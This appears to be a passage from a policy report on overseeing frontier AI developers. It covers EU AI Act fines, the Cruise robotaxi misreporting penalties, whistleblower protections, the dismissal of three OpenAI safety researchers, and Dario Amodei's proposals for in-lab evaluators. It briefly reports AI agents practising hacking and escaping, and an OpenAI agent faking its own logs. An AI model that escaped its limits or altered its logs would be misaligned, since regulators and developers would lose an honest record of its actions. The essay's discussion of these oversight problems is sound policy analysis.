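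Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider for negligence, so the companies cannot fully defend themselves by saying that they never intended their agents to attack anyone. The Commission would ask what precautions the company took before letting a model practise hacking.

A fine might not be the most useful outcome. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider facing market restrictions can say it has shut down the model and switched to another. He would rather examine whether the companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice, and suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. That restriction would deal with the cause of the escapes, but it would be hard to impose if a court found that the Act doesn't cover testing. The companies could still agree to it voluntarily.

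### How regulators punished Cruise

The EU has not yet completed such a case, but American authorities have punished an AI company for misreporting. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to the road-safety regulator NHTSA.

| Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
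| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision, in September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, under an agreement to defer prosecution for three years |

In the last agreement, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. An earlier review by a law firm that Cruise hired gave a more innocent account of its meetings with officials. It said that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they didn't mention the dragging.

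The three fines came to about $2.1 million, less than Cruise was losing every day in 2023. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in its most important market. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand. The scandal was probably one of several reasons.

Officials could prove that the reports were incomplete because the Department of Motor Vehicles eventually obtained a video. An AI agent leaves no such video, so if it fakes its own logs, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, even an honest company may send regulators a false account. The Cruise case is therefore good evidence that authorities can punish misreporting when an independent record exists. It is also a reason to make developers keep logs that their models can't alter.

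### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may be the only people who know that a report is incomplete. SB 53 protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for disclosing a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, though New York's general labour law protects some of them.

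In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The directive also protects people who go public in some situations, such as when the authorities fail to act in time. But an engineer in San Francisco would find it hard to rely on European employment law.

Third parties who give the AI Office information take a risk too, because a company under investigation has a right to see much of the file. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft rules on access to the file but asks for stronger protection for these third parties.

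A dispute at OpenAI suggests a possible limit to these protections. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

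The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, which evaluates AI models for OpenAI and others. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

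Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against its critics.

SB 53 might not have protected a disclosure to METR, because METR is an outside evaluator, not an authority, a manager or a colleague. California could add approved evaluators to the list of people to whom protected disclosures can be made, on condition that they keep trade secrets and security flaws confidential. Companies have a fair interest in controlling such information, but evaluators can't do their job properly if they hear only what management approves.

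### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed much stronger supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants federal legislation requiring frontier laboratories to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

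Evaluators inside the laboratories would reduce the regulator's dependence on what companies choose to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, and limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would need the same independence, so the government, not the laboratory, should appoint and pay them.

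A power to block training would apply before release, so it would also avoid the EU's difficulty with the research exemption. It is the most intrusive of the proposals and the hardest to use well, because officials would have to judge the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, mainly from its predecessors and its developer's plans. As with a shutdown, the law should require specific evidence, such as a failed safety test on the previous model, and allow the company a quick appeal.

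David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of large AI companies often use it for a related danger, that established firms will ask for rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Such rules exist, and they can burden small companies more than large ones. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. Anthropic would also have an advantage if the law adopted the tests it already runs.

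But the charge doesn't apply to every part of the plan. A power to block training would affect the leading laboratories first, including Anthropic, which is facing the Commission's questions. Congress could exempt start-ups by copying the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. The choice of evaluators and the design of the tests are most open to capture, because the government would be tempted to take both its evaluators and its tests from the laboratories. Congress could guard against this by funding its own testers and publishing their methods, so that smaller companies and outside researchers can challenge them.
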